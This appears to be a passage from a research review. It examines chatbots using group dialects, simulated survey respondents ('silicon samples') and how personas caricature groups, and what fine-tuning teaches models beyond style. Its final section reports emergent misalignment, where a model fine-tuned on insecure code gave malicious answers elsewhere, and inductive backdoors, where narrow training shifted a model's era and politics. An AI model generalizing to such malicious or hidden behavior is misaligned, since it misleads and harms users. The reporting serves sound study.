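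How developers should respond depends on whether speakers object to bad imitations or to any imitation. Developers can fix bad imitations with lighter dialect and better examples, but if speakers object to being imitated at all, a more accurate imitation might make the problem worse.

The quality of the imitation seems to matter a great deal, since heavy AAE does worse than light AAE in both text and speech. It does not explain everything, because students marked down even light, faithful AAE in writing. But few speakers seem to object on principle to a chatbot using AAE. In the study by Sandoval and colleagues, most participants disagreed that they would be offended if a chatbot produced the AAE they had read from GPT-4o-mini. In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, the researchers classified 1.4% of the AAE speakers' comments as calling the AAE assistant disrespectful, and 15.6% as praising the standard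 assistant for being easy to understand. The comments were short, and people may not mention every objection they have, so these shares are only a rough guide.

A preference for standard English can come from prejudice. One AAE speaker thought the standard assistant sounded intelligent and the AAE one sounded as if it did not know "proper English". Supporters of inclusion could fairly reply that such attitudes will last as long as every machine speaks standard English. Similarly, Germans see the Saxon dialect as less educated than standard German, though also friendlier, according to surveys that Bui and colleagues cite. A Saxon chatbot might therefore be likeable but struggle to win trust.

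### Letting the user choose

Sandoval and colleagues asked 104 Black Americans which variety of English they wanted AI systems to use in several situations, including customer service, an educational avatar, a personal assistant and software that completes emails or text messages. For each situation, participants chose whether the system should always use standard English, always use African American English, match the user automatically or offer a setting, or said they had no preference.

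Most answers favoured either standard English or a setting that lets the user switch. Standard English was the more popular choice in formal situations, particularly for email. People were more open to AAE in casual situations, and automatic matching was more acceptable for text messages than elsewhere. This helps reconcile the survey with the experiments, because AAE speakers may prefer standard English from an assistant answering factual questions and still want the option of AAE when chatting or writing to a friend.

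A setting also suits a group whose members disagree. Users of queer slang in *Not Like Us, Hunty* had almost no preference on average (d = 0.009), but they disagreed enough that any single voice would have disappointed many of them. The researchers marked 32% of their comments as positive about the slang assistant and 8% as negative, and others complained that it overdid the slang.

Automatic matching would save users from having to find a setting, but the system has to recognise their dialect first. Oh and colleagues tested 17 models on conversations in nine national varieties of English, and the best model identified the variety correctly in about 70% of them. Claude Opus 4.1 recognised Canadian English only 33% of the time and mistook it for American English almost as often. Newer models may do better, but a wrong guess about a person's dialect can still come across as a guess about their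 race or nationality. A setting avoids this risk because the system doesn't have to guess.

The case for offering a choice still rests mainly on what people say they want. None of these studies gave people a chatbot with such a setting and watched whether they used it. The survey was also small, with 104 participants, 81 of whom had attended at least some college.

A dialect setting would not satisfy everyone who objects to appropriation. It protects users from a voice they dislike, but anyone could switch it on, including people who want to make fun of the dialect. It also would not remove stereotypes by itself, so the developer would still have to keep the content the same with the setting on or off. One way is to translate a finished answer into the dialect, as *Finding A Voice* did.

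Some chatbots play a character with a fixed identity, so users cannot choose how the chatbot speaks. One example is Liv, which Meta presented as a Black woman. Users who dislike how Liv speaks can only stop talking to it.

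## Silicon samples compared with group averages

A chatbot can sound right to people who speak a group's dialect and still express opinions that few people in the group hold. Researchers can check for this by asking a model the same questions that surveys have asked members of the group and comparing the answers.

### How researchers make a silicon sample

Researchers start with a survey that people have already answered. They write each respondent's traits, such as age, sex, religion and education, into a persona prompt. The model answers the survey questions as each persona, and the researchers compare its answers with the real ones, either for the whole sample or for one group at a time.

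Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, used the profiles of 2,012 Singaporeans from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. GPT-5.4 answered 27 questions about immigration and ethics 30 times for each profile, which made 60,360 simulated respondents. Asking a few questions at a time cost about $604. Putting all the questions in one prompt cost half as much and was no less accurate. The average answers were moderately close to the real ones.

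### The case for silicon samples

The method comes from Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*. People usually treat bias as a single fault that runs through a whole model. Argyle and colleagues argued that a model contains many biases, for and against each group, because it learned from many kinds of people. A suitable profile should then bring out the attitudes of the matching group. They call the closeness of this match algorithmic fidelity, and they proposed four tests for it:

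- Readers cannot tell the model's answers from human ones.
- Readers can work out the respondent's background from the answers.
- The answers fit the profile in form, tone and content.
- Attitudes, demographics and behaviour are related to each other as they are in human data.

"Out of One, Many: Using Language Models to Simulate Human Samples" tested GPT-3, an early model, on American politics. Each prompt was a short first-person biography of a real survey respondent that ended with words such as "In 2016, I voted for", and the study recorded the probability GPT-3 gave to each candidate's name. GPT-3 gave Donald Trump an average probability of 43.2% in 2016, while 47.7% of the respondents had voted for him. Its predictions also matched 87% of the individual votes.

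The biographies included the person's party, which makes a vote fairly easy to guess. GPT-3 matched 97% of strong partisans' votes in 2016 but only 62% of independents' votes. In 2020, it matched only 53% of independents' votes, little better than chance.

In another test, GPT-3 and real people each listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans. Raters judged that people had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's lists. One simulated Democrat described Republicans as "ignorant" and "racist". Real partisans also use such words, so an accurate silicon sample will repeat people's prejudices about each other.

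Argyle and colleagues proposed using silicon samples to try out ideas before paying for human participants, and their word-list study cost $29. They did not claim that GPT-3 could simulate a particular person.

The commercial case rests largely on the product test by Colgate-Palmolive and PyMC Labs. Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* that models asked to rate a product from 1 to 5 mostly chose 3, while most real shoppers chose 4 or 5. So the researchers had the models write a sentence about how likely they were to buy the product. They then used software to measure how close that sentence was in meaning to five reference sentences, one for each point on the scale.

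This method reached about 90% of human reliability, which is a ratio of two correlations, not the share of answers that were right. Repeating a survey with different people gives somewhat different results, so the researchers repeatedly split the real respondents into halves and measured how well the two halves agreed on which products were more appealing. If the halves had a correlation of 0.70 with each other and the simulated shoppers had a correlation of 0.63 with people, the score would be 0.63 / 0.70, or 90%.

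When the researchers left out the profiles, Gemini 2.0 Flash's score for ranking the products fell from 92% to 50%, although its overall spread of ratings was very close to the real one. Nearly every product had an average rating of about 4, so a model could match the spread without distinguishing popular products from unpopular ones.

When given profiles, the models also reproduced some differences between age and income groups. They did less well on gender and region, but these factors made little difference to what people said they would buy. The study therefore supports using profiles to compare products, but it provides little evidence about whether models represent ethnic groups accurately.

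### Measuring how far apart two sets of answers are

Many researchers compare a model with a group by using the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance. It is the least amount of movement needed to turn one set of answers into the other, counting both how many answers have to move and how far. Suppose people and a model answer a question on a five-point scale as follows:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
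|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10% | 20% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Model | 5% | 15% | 40% | 25% | 15% |
| People, running total | 10% | 30% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| Model, running total | 5% | 20% | 60% | 85% | 100% |
| Gap between totals | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

The gaps add up to 30 percentage points, so the distance is:

0.05 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0 = 0.3

On average, each answer has to move 0.3 of a step. The largest possible distance on this scale is 4, when everyone chooses 1 and the model always chooses 5. Researchers often turn the distance into a similarity score, which here is 1 − 0.3/4, or 0.925.

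In this example the averages also differ by 0.3 (3.0 for people and 3.3 for the model), because all the movement is in one direction. But two groups can have the same average and still answer very differently. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives the example of a Reddit comment that four men and four women rated for offensiveness. The men chose 2, 2, 3 and 3, and the women chose 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both averages are 2.5, but the Wasserstein distance is 1.

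### Whether naming a group brings the answers closer

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) was the first large test and covered nine models that are now very old. Without a persona, the models' answers to American opinion polls differed more from the general public's than those of any of 60 demographic groups did. The groups that the models matched worst included people over 65, widowed people and Mormons.

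The researchers then prompted the models to answer 500 contentious questions as members of 22 groups. Most models' answers moved somewhat closer to the group's, but they still matched some groups much better than others. This is a generous estimate of the improvement, because the researchers tried three prompts for each question and kept whichever worked best.

Occhipinti and colleagues show that a small average effect can hide gains for some groups and losses for others. They had 23 open models rate how offensive, polite or intimate a text was, with and without a demographic profile, and compared the ratings with those of 971 people. The base models' ratings moved closer to every group's when the models were given that group's profile. The post-trained models' ratings moved closer to those of white people and men, but further from those of women, Asian people and Black people.

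Similarity fell most on ratings of offensiveness. Telling a post-trained model to answer as a Black person lowered its similarity to Black raters by 0.074, or about 0.3 of a step on the five-point scale, which is as large as the distance in the worked example.

The profiles also exaggerated or invented differences between groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black people rated the comments 0.052 more offensive than average, but a Black profile raised the post-trained models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost the same as everyone else's, yet a female profile raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the models were following a stereotype of who takes offence.

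A stereotype may not explain the whole loss. Models that raised their offensiveness ratings generally moved away from the human ratings, whichever group they were playing. For politeness, which the models had initially underrated, profiles tended to raise the ratings and so bring them closer to the human ones. But fewer than half of the profiles moved the ratings in the direction in which the real group differed. A profile can therefore improve a model's score even if the model has learned nothing about the group.

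Adding more details to a profile does not reliably help. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) tried every combination of up to nine attributes with five small models, on tasks such as rating toxicity and politeness. They measured agreement with people by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On toxicity, Mistral-7B scored 0.276 without a profile and 0.323 when the prompt gave the person's politics and whether they were LGBTQ. The full set of attributes did not give the best result on any task. On politeness, four of the five models did best with no profile.

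The first of these findings is partly due to the number of possible prompts. Eight attributes can form 255 combinations, and only one contains all eight, so the full prompt would rarely be the best even if extra details were harmless. But the full profile did significantly worse for most models on toxicity, so chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The researchers also found that the attributes that most influenced people's ratings did not reliably improve a model's ratings.

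### Which groups the models get wrong

*Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models predict the most common survey answer in each of 48 groups in Singapore, such as Malays aged 35 to 44 or Chinese Buddhists. GPT-4.1 was right 57.4% of the time. The models were generally more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian profiles. The table shows some results for seven open models before any further training on survey answers.

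| Group | People in the survey | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Malay, aged 35–44 | 41 | 38.1% |
| Malay, aged 55–64 | 46 | 39.7% |
| Indian, aged 35–44 | 51 | 40.7% |
| Malay Muslim, all ages | 227 | 44.0% |
| Chinese Buddhist, all ages | 517 | 44.4% |
| Chinese, aged 16–24 | 113 | 48.9% |
| Chinese Protestant, all ages | 327 | 49.4% |

Small samples may explain part of the gap. Among 41 people, the most common answer can lead the next by only one or two people, and a different 41 might have favored another answer. All the Malay and Indian age groups had fewer than 60 respondents, while every Chinese age group had more than 100. When Tan and colleagues grouped people by religion instead, the models were almost as accurate for Malay Muslims as for Chinese Buddhists. The models were still noticeably more accurate for Chinese Protestants, so sample size is probably not the only cause.

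Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports that simulated opinion among Black and Hispanic Americans was wrong by about 15 percentage points on average, and that errors reached 30 points for small subgroups. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in this result.

### Prompting with a national culture

Telling a model to answer as someone from a particular country usually moves its answers toward that country's, but not very far. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, tested eight models on Hofstede's cultural dimensions, a set of scores for national cultural traits such as individualism. Most models were closest to the United States by default. Seven moved closer to the intended country when a system prompt named it, but they had trouble with Japan and China, even though two of the models were Chinese.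 *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) also found that some combinations of model and country remained difficult after software had optimised the prompts.

The wording of the request matters as well. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four models. They tried three prompts, which told the model that the user was from a particular country, asked it to answer as a person from there, or asked it to predict how such a person would answer. The distance between the models' answers and the real ones started between 0.31 and 0.37, and the table shows how much each prompt reduced it.

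| Model | User from the country | Answer as a person from there | Predict a person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Three of the four models were better at predicting a country's answers than at answering as someone from that country. A model that speaks as a Jordanian or an Indian may therefore represent the views of people in that country less accurately than it would if asked what they think.

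These distances could not have reached zero, because each model gave a single answer to each question, while people disagree. If people split 10/20/40/20/10 on a five-point scale, even the best single answer, 3, leaves a distance of 0.2 on the measure Wedgwood and colleagues used. So the improvements are a little more impressive than they look.

*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) provides the clearest evidence about what a country's name contributes to a model's answers. Wang used two small open models to simulate 685 respondents from each of 30 countries in the European Social Survey. For each of 42 questions, Wang calculated the correlation between the models' average answers for the countries and the real averages. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of averages rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

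When the profiles given to Qwen 2.5 7B contained only age, birth year and gender, the median correlation was −0.03. Adding the country raised it to 0.52. The country's name alone also gave 0.52, while a full profile of 20 characteristics gave 0.44. The model was clearly using the name, because giving respondents the wrong country produced worse results than giving none.

But the model may have reached a correlation of 0.52 by learning each country's reputation, which is sometimes accurate, rather than what people there think. Wang points out that the survey comparison cannot distinguish between the two, and that people often agree about a nation's character without being right.

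On some questions the model ranked the countries almost backwards. On whether same-sex couples should be allowed to adopt, the correlation was −0.73. The main cause was the answer scale, though a researcher could easily mistake the result for prejudice about particular countries. On questions like this one, a higher number meant less agreement, and the prompt gave only the numbers. Labeling the two ends of the scale in words largely solved the problem.

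Wang also compared the model's estimates of a country's answers with the average answers of neighbouring countries. On a scale from 0 to 1, the neighbours' average was typically off by 0.056 and the model by 0.180. The neighbours' average was more accurate on 41 of the 42 questions. This method requires survey data from nearby countries, so it cannot be used in a region where nobody has run the survey.

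Wedgwood and colleagues found that questions about trust in institutions were among the hardest for their models, while in Wang's study they were among the easiest. The studies used different measures, which may explain this. A model can score well on Wang's correlations by putting countries in the right order, even if it is wrong about how much trust there is in each.

### What an accurate average leaves open

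A model can get a group's average right while misrepresenting most of the people in it. Suppose 80% of a group's younger half and 40% of its older half support a policy, so that overall support is 60%. If a model swapped the two halves' figures, its overall estimate would still be 60%, but its estimates for both the young and the old would be wrong.

For this reason, *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should test whether a model can predict each respondent's answers. The models in Wang's study could not. Within a country, the typical correlation between a simulated person's answers and the real person's was at most 0.03. A simple statistical formula based on five demographic facts reached 0.21, so the profiles contained information that the models did not use.

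*Answering the persona, not the person* reports better results for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, whose profiles also included people's personal values. Their answers had correlations of 0.59 and 0.55 with the typical answer for someone with the same profile, but only 0.28 and 0.26 with the actual person's answers. No model could do well on the second measure, because people with the same profile disagree. Even the typical answer would have a correlation of only about 0.44 with individuals' answers. But a chatbot that plays one person has to give that person some opinion, and these models usually gave the one the profile suggested.

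Comparisons based on multiple-choice surveys also leave out the reasons a model gives, so they would count a matching answer as correct even if the reason behind it was a stereotype. Wedgwood and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Durmus and colleagues in which prompts that named a country led to stereotyped justifications.

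## Silicon samples and the variety within groups

A silicon sample can have accurate group averages and still be a caricature, in which a person's group predicts their opinions far more strongly than it does among real people.

### How a correct average can hide a caricature

Suppose two groups of equal size answer a question on a five-point scale. Group A averages 3.0 and group B averages 3.4. Within each group the standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from the average, is 1.0.

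Each group's average lies 0.2 from the overall average of 3.2, so differences between the groups contribute 0.2² = 0.04 to the total variance. Differences within the groups contribute 1.0² = 1.00. The share of the variance that group membership explains is:

0.04 / (0.04 + 1.00) = 0.04, or about 4%

Now suppose a model reproduces both averages exactly, but the standard deviation within each group is only 0.3:

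0.04 / (0.04 + 0.09) = 0.31, or about 31%

If the answers follow a bell curve, a random member of group B gives a higher answer than a random member of group A 61% of the time among real people and 83% of the time in the silicon sample. A test that compares averages would not detect this difference.

This share, which statisticians call eta-squared, also rises when a model exaggerates the gap between groups. With the standard deviation still at 1.0, group averages 1.33 points apart would also give 31%. A high eta-squared therefore shows that group membership predicts too much, but it doesn't show whether the model made each group too uniform or pushed the group averages too far apart.

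### Models compared with members and outsiders

Wang and colleagues tested for both flattening and misportrayal with 3,200 American participants and 16 identities defined by race, gender, race and gender together, age, or disability. For each identity, some participants answered as themselves and others answered as a member of a group they did not belong to, as when a white person answered as a Black person. In July and August 2023, the researchers put the same questions to Llama 2, Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, instructing each model to speak from the perspective of a member of the group living in America. Each model and each of the two sets of participants gave 100 answers per identity.

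The participants and models wrote short answers instead of choosing from a list. One question was about what it is like to belong to the group in American society. Two more were about political issues, which the researchers picked because these groups disagreed about them most in a national survey.

The researchers then used six measures to test whether a model's answers were closer to the members' answers or to the outsiders'. One measure compared each model answer's distance from the most similar answer by a member with its distance from the most similar answer by an outsider. Others compared shared words or positions on a five-point scale. Six measures and four models gave 24 comparisons for the question about belonging and 48 for the political questions.

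On the question about belonging, the models were significantly closer to outsiders in 16 of 24 comparisons for nonbinary people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 23 for white people. On the political questions, they were significantly closer to outsiders in 32 of 48 comparisons for nonbinary people, 27 for people with impaired vision, 27 for Generation Z and 26 for women, but only 15 for white people.

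Chance alone would produce about one such result in 48. But the six measures all used the same texts, so the 32 results amount to far fewer than 32 separate findings. The counts also don't measure the size of the difference. Members and outsiders often gave similar answers, so a model could be closer to the outsiders without being far from the members.

Role-play may explain part of the result, as in the comparison by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, since only the members were writing as themselves. But it can't explain all of it, because role-play applied to every group and the results differed greatly between groups.

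The models did not misportray anyone on two annotation tasks. In one, they spoke as people of different races and explained whether three messages were toxic. In the other, they spoke as men, women or nonbinary people and rewrote text to make it more positive. Group members and outsiders also differed least on these tasks, so a model had little to get wrong. Wang and colleagues consider annotation one of the less risky uses of simulated people, but the offensiveness ratings that Occhipinti and colleagues collected cast doubt on that.

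### Flattening, and attempts to undo it

All four models gave less varied answers than real members on nearly every measure. In 100 answers to a question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only about three of the five points on the scale. That figure is a little uncertain, because participants placed their own answers on the scale while GPT-3.5 placed the models' answers. The measures based on the text of the answers don't have this problem, and they also showed less variety.

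In answers about being nonbinary, the models often described the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored. Their answers lacked the complications that real participants raised. One participant wrote, "I identify as transmasculine and use both he/him and they/them pronouns."

Wang and colleagues tried two remedies. To reduce misportrayal, they replaced labels such as "a Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre. The answers for Black men and women usually moved closer to those of real members, except for Llama 2's answers for Black men. Names helped less with white men and women. The researchers also told the models to speak exactly like the named person instead of from a group's perspective, so the names may not account for all of the improvement. Names also cannot help with groups that a name doesn't identify, such as people with impaired vision.

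To reduce flattening, researchers raised GPT-4's temperature from 1.0 to 1.2 and then 1.4. At 1.4 it wrote nonsense, and its answers contained more unusual word combinations than people's did but remained less varied on the other three measures.

Developers who only want a wide range of answers may not need group labels. When the researchers gave the models invented personal details, personality types or star signs instead, at least one of these alternatives produced as many distinct answers as age, race or gender did. The labels also added mannerisms, such as GPT-4 opening with "Hey girl!" when answering as a Black woman and "Hey buddy" when answering as a white man.

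### How much a profile determines in newer models

The main 2026 studies of silicon samples did not ask people outside a group to imitate it, so the evidence for misportrayal still comes from 2023 models. The evidence about variety within groups is more recent.

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) measured eta-squared in people and in models. They used 10 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and 16 from the World Values Survey. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama 3 models answered as people with given demographic profiles.

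Political views explained about 10% of the variance in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, they explained about 1.5% among people and up to 67% in a model. Real conservatives and liberals hardly differ in how much they trust banks, but a company relying on the simulation would conclude that they differ sharply.

These are extreme cases. On the American questions, eta-squared was typically only 3 to 10 percentage points higher in the models than in people, and some of that excess may be due to chance. Chen and colleagues calculated the human figures from thousands of respondents but the models' figures from about 100 per question, and small samples inflate eta-squared. With seven political categories and 100 respondents, eta-squared would average about 6% even if politics made no difference, though chance can't explain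 a figure of 67%.

It also cannot explain the most striking result from the World Values Survey. People with different levels of education differed by less than 5 percentage points on whether the government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone, but they differed by 74 points in Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers.

The researchers also compared the models with a lookup table that predicts the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. On the American questions, the table was right 58.9% of the time, and no model did better. On the World Values Survey, it was right 38.8% of the time, while the models were right 17.0% to 24.9% of the time when they had to give a single answer. But when the models gave a probability for each option, their totals for the American questions were very close to the real ones. The more capable Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated the role of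 demographics more than the smaller Haiku 4.5.

*Answering the persona, not the person* shows whether the cause is uniform groups or exaggerated gaps between groups. Each profile gave a person's country, nine facts about their circumstances and 21 personal values. The table splits the variance in answers into the part the profile explains and the part it doesn't, with the total variance of real people's answers set to 1.

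| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained by the profile | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Unexplained | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Total | 1.000 | 0.872 | 0.615 |

Both causes were at work. The models exaggerated the differences between people with different profiles and understated the differences among people with the same profile. The paper calls this over-determination. A check of the total spread could easily miss it, because Gemini's total spread was close to the human one, and its answers varied more than people's on six of the 15 questions.

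Gemini ran at a temperature of 0, which suppresses variety, but GPT-5-mini ran at 1 and its answers had even less unexplained variation than Gemini's. The variation between GPT-5-mini's repeated answers to the same question was only 12% of the unexplained variation among people.

Noise in survey answers can make real people look less predictable than they are, but it would have to account for more than three quarters of the variation in a typical human answer to explain the whole gap.

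Over-determination can come from a person's individual values rather than a stereotype about their group. Personal values accounted for about 70% of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers, compared with 37% in people's. Country explained less variance in GPT-5-mini's answers than in people's (0.037 against 0.060). Gemini, however, exaggerated the effect of people's circumstances, such as age, income and education, almost fourfold. When the researchers removed the three most influential attributes from GPT-5-mini's profiles, its answers became more uniform, and the share giving the most common answer rose from 45% to 55%.

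### Right totals from the wrong people

Over-determination can make uncommon experiences disappear. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, Doudkin (2026) asked panels of up to 500 simulated Americans or Germans to tick every option that applied to them. In the three surveys where the simulated and real populations matched, no simulated respondent chose 66 of the 128 options, counting each option once per model. About 22% of real Americans reported a visit to an emergency room, but in two of five models no simulated American did.

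This probably happened because each simulated person had only four traits, and for almost any such profile the best guess is that the person did not go to an emergency room. If the model gives that best guess for all 500 simulated people, the results imply that nobody in the country goes.

When Doudkin asked for probabilities instead, every option received some support, and the totals usually came closer to the real ones. A panel can therefore pass a comparison with published results. But Doudkin also asked the models directly what share of the population would choose each option, without describing any individuals. These estimates were off by 6.27 percentage points on average, compared with 12.39 for the panels that ticked options, and were more accurate in all nine comparisons. The panels that gave probabilities were off by 5.34 points on average, after a correction for one survey's limit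 on the number of choices, but they beat the direct estimates in only four of the nine comparisons.

Accurate totals are no evidence that a model has simulated people if it can estimate those totals about as well without simulating anyone. The accuracy may also not carry over to smaller groups. For three demographic groups whose results nobody had published, neither method did better on average than repeating the national figures, although that test used only two models. Doudkin has a commercial interest in synthetic panels, but these results do little to advance it.

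A simulated panel may match a real group's level of support on every issue and still contain combinations of views that no one in the group holds. Suppose half of a real group supports both gun control and legal abortion, and the other half opposes both. A model could produce a group in which half supports only gun control and half supports only legal abortion. Support for each would be 50%, as in the real group, but no simulated person would share both views with any real member.

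Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, devised a test for this. They used 100 questions from each of two surveys of Americans, one on values and one on elections. For each real person, they found the simulated person with the most similar full set of answers and measured the distance between them. The score is the distance within which 95% of the real people had their closest simulated match, divided by the distance within which 95% had their closest match among the other real people. A score of 1 means that the silicon sample resembles the group as well as another sample of real people would, and higher scores are worse.

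| Source of answers | Values survey | Election survey |
|---|---|---|
| Another sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random answers that preserve correlations between pairs of questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Random answers, each question separate | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |

The models did worse than a program that drew the answer to each question separately at random. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, since the random programs used the real group's answers and the models were given only its demographics. When Kumagae and Kaneko corrected the models' totals for each question, the models did better than this program, so they had learned something about which opinions go together. They still did worse than a second random program that preserved the correlations between answers.

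The models also failed in different ways. Llama 3.3 70B produced mostly typical people and left out the unusual ones. On the election survey, GPT-5.4 nano produced people whose combinations of answers were unlike those of anyone in the real sample. Changing the temperature made little difference. More reasoning and more powerful models helped somewhat, but no setting did as well as the program that preserved correlations.

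*Answering the persona, not the person* found that real Europeans' answers to its 15 questions varied along nearly ten independent dimensions, while the models' answers varied along only about five. A simulated person's views on a few subjects therefore predict their other views better than a real person's would.

### Agents built from interviews

Defenders of the method can reply that these samples fail because a demographic profile contains so little information about any one person. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* describes an attempt to capture the idiosyncratic influences on people's attitudes by interviewing them at length.

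In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, on subjects from their childhood to their views on current issues. The participants also completed surveys. In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 received one person's material at a time and answered other questions as that person. The researchers removed questions that overlapped with the material, and surveyed the participants again two weeks later to see how consistent people are.

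| Measure | Demographics only | Interview and survey | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers matching the person's own | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% after two weeks |
| Spread of answers (standard deviation) | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average strength of correlation between two answers | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Average strength of correlation between an attitude and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

This is good evidence that richer information reduces caricature. Across eight measures of distortion, the interviews and surveys together closed about half the gap between the demographic simulations and real people. The first column is strong evidence that the problem persists in a current model. Always guessing the sample's most common answer would have matched 59.3% of answers, so the demographic profiles improved accuracy by only about one percentage point.

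Simulations based on a short biography were less accurate than those based on an interview. When participants wrote a paragraph about themselves, the simulations based on it matched 59.7% of their answers. These simulations matched a prediction from the person's demographics 15.6 percentage points more often than they matched the person's own answers. Simulations based on the interview and survey matched the person's answers 3.6 points more often than the demographic prediction.

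The benefit came almost entirely from the content of the interviews rather than each person's way of speaking. When the researchers replaced the interviews with bullet-point summaries that removed individual phrasing, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. Discarding a random 80% of each interview lowered it to 67.1%.

Interviews made the simulations no better at predicting how people would behave in games played for real money, and all eight distortions remained to some degree. All the participants were interviewed in English in the United States. Other attempts with detailed personal data have been less successful. *Answering the persona, not the person* cites 19 studies by Peng and colleagues (2026) in which simulated and real answers had an average correlation of about 0.2.

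An interview also changes what the model simulates, from a group to a particular person who has agreed to take part. This is of little use to a company that wants a chatbot to sound like a typical Texan or a member of Generation Z.

### Use in pilot studies only

A more modest defence is that silicon samples should be used only to prepare studies, as Argyle and colleagues proposed. Wang and colleagues accept this use, and also accept silicon samples in some cases where a study would be too expensive or would distress participants. *Answering the persona, not the person* recommends them for testing questionnaires and comparing broad groups, although Chen and colleagues' results cast doubt on comparing groups.

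The best evidence for using simulations in pilot studies comes from five published experiments that Park and colleagues repeated with both their participants and the simulations. The simulations were good at showing which experiments had larger effects. With the interview and survey material, the correlation between simulated and real effect sizes was 0.92, though five experiments are very few.

The simulations exaggerated the size of the effects, by a median factor of 8.2 when based on demographics and 4.9 when based on interviews and surveys. This matters because researchers often use a pilot study to decide how many participants they need. To have the conventional 80% chance of detecting an effect, a study with two groups needs roughly 16/d² people in each, where d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. An effect of 0.2 requires about 400 people per group. If a simulation exaggerates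 it 4.9 times, to 0.98, researchers who use it as a pilot will recruit about 17 per group and probably miss the effect.

Simulations can also suggest an effect where there is none. In one of the five experiments, real participants showed no significant effect, but the simulations based on demographics did. Testing a questionnaire on simulated respondents carries a similar risk. A researcher who tried Doudkin's list of life events on some of these models might delete the item about emergency rooms because no simulated respondent chose it.

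## What models learn besides style when they are fine-tuned

Developers who want a model to always speak in a group's voice can fine-tune it instead of prompting it, and a few hundred examples may be enough. But the model uses the changed weights for every answer, so fine-tuning can also affect behaviour unrelated to the examples.

The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which a model behaves badly in many areas after fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and others trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Slang and dialect, unlike insecure code, are not harmful in themselves, so experiments with harmless training examples are a better guide to what models learn from group voices.

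### Old bird names

Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025), in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which a user asks for a bird species and the assistant gives a name that was used in the 19th century but no longer is. The model then answered questions on other subjects as if it were the 19th century. It cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and gave the number of US states as 38.

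Two similar experiments involved nationality. When the researchers trained a model to use the German names of cities that are now in Poland or Czechia, it behaved as if it were in Germany in the 1920s to 1940s. When they trained another to name only Israeli dishes, it gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. A company might well want a cooking assistant that favours one country's food, and would probably not expect this to change the assistant's answers about politics.

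Betley and colleagues explain the bird result by asking which kind of speaker would make the training examples likely. Suppose a modern assistant gives an outdated bird name 1% of the time and a 19th-century speaker gives one 50% of the time. Each example then favours the 19th-century speaker by a factor of 50. After five examples the factor is:

(0.50 / 0.01)⁵ = 50⁵, or about 310 million

Even if the model had initially rated the 19th-century speaker a million times less likely, that speaker would now be about 300 times more likely.

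This does not yet explain the telegraph, because a speaker who is old-fashioned only about birds fits the examples equally well. But such a speaker was less likely from the start, since GPT-4.1 learned from many texts by people of the 19th century and presumably from none by people who were Victorian only about birds. The researchers offer this explanation after the fact and do not claim that it predicts the effects of other training sets.

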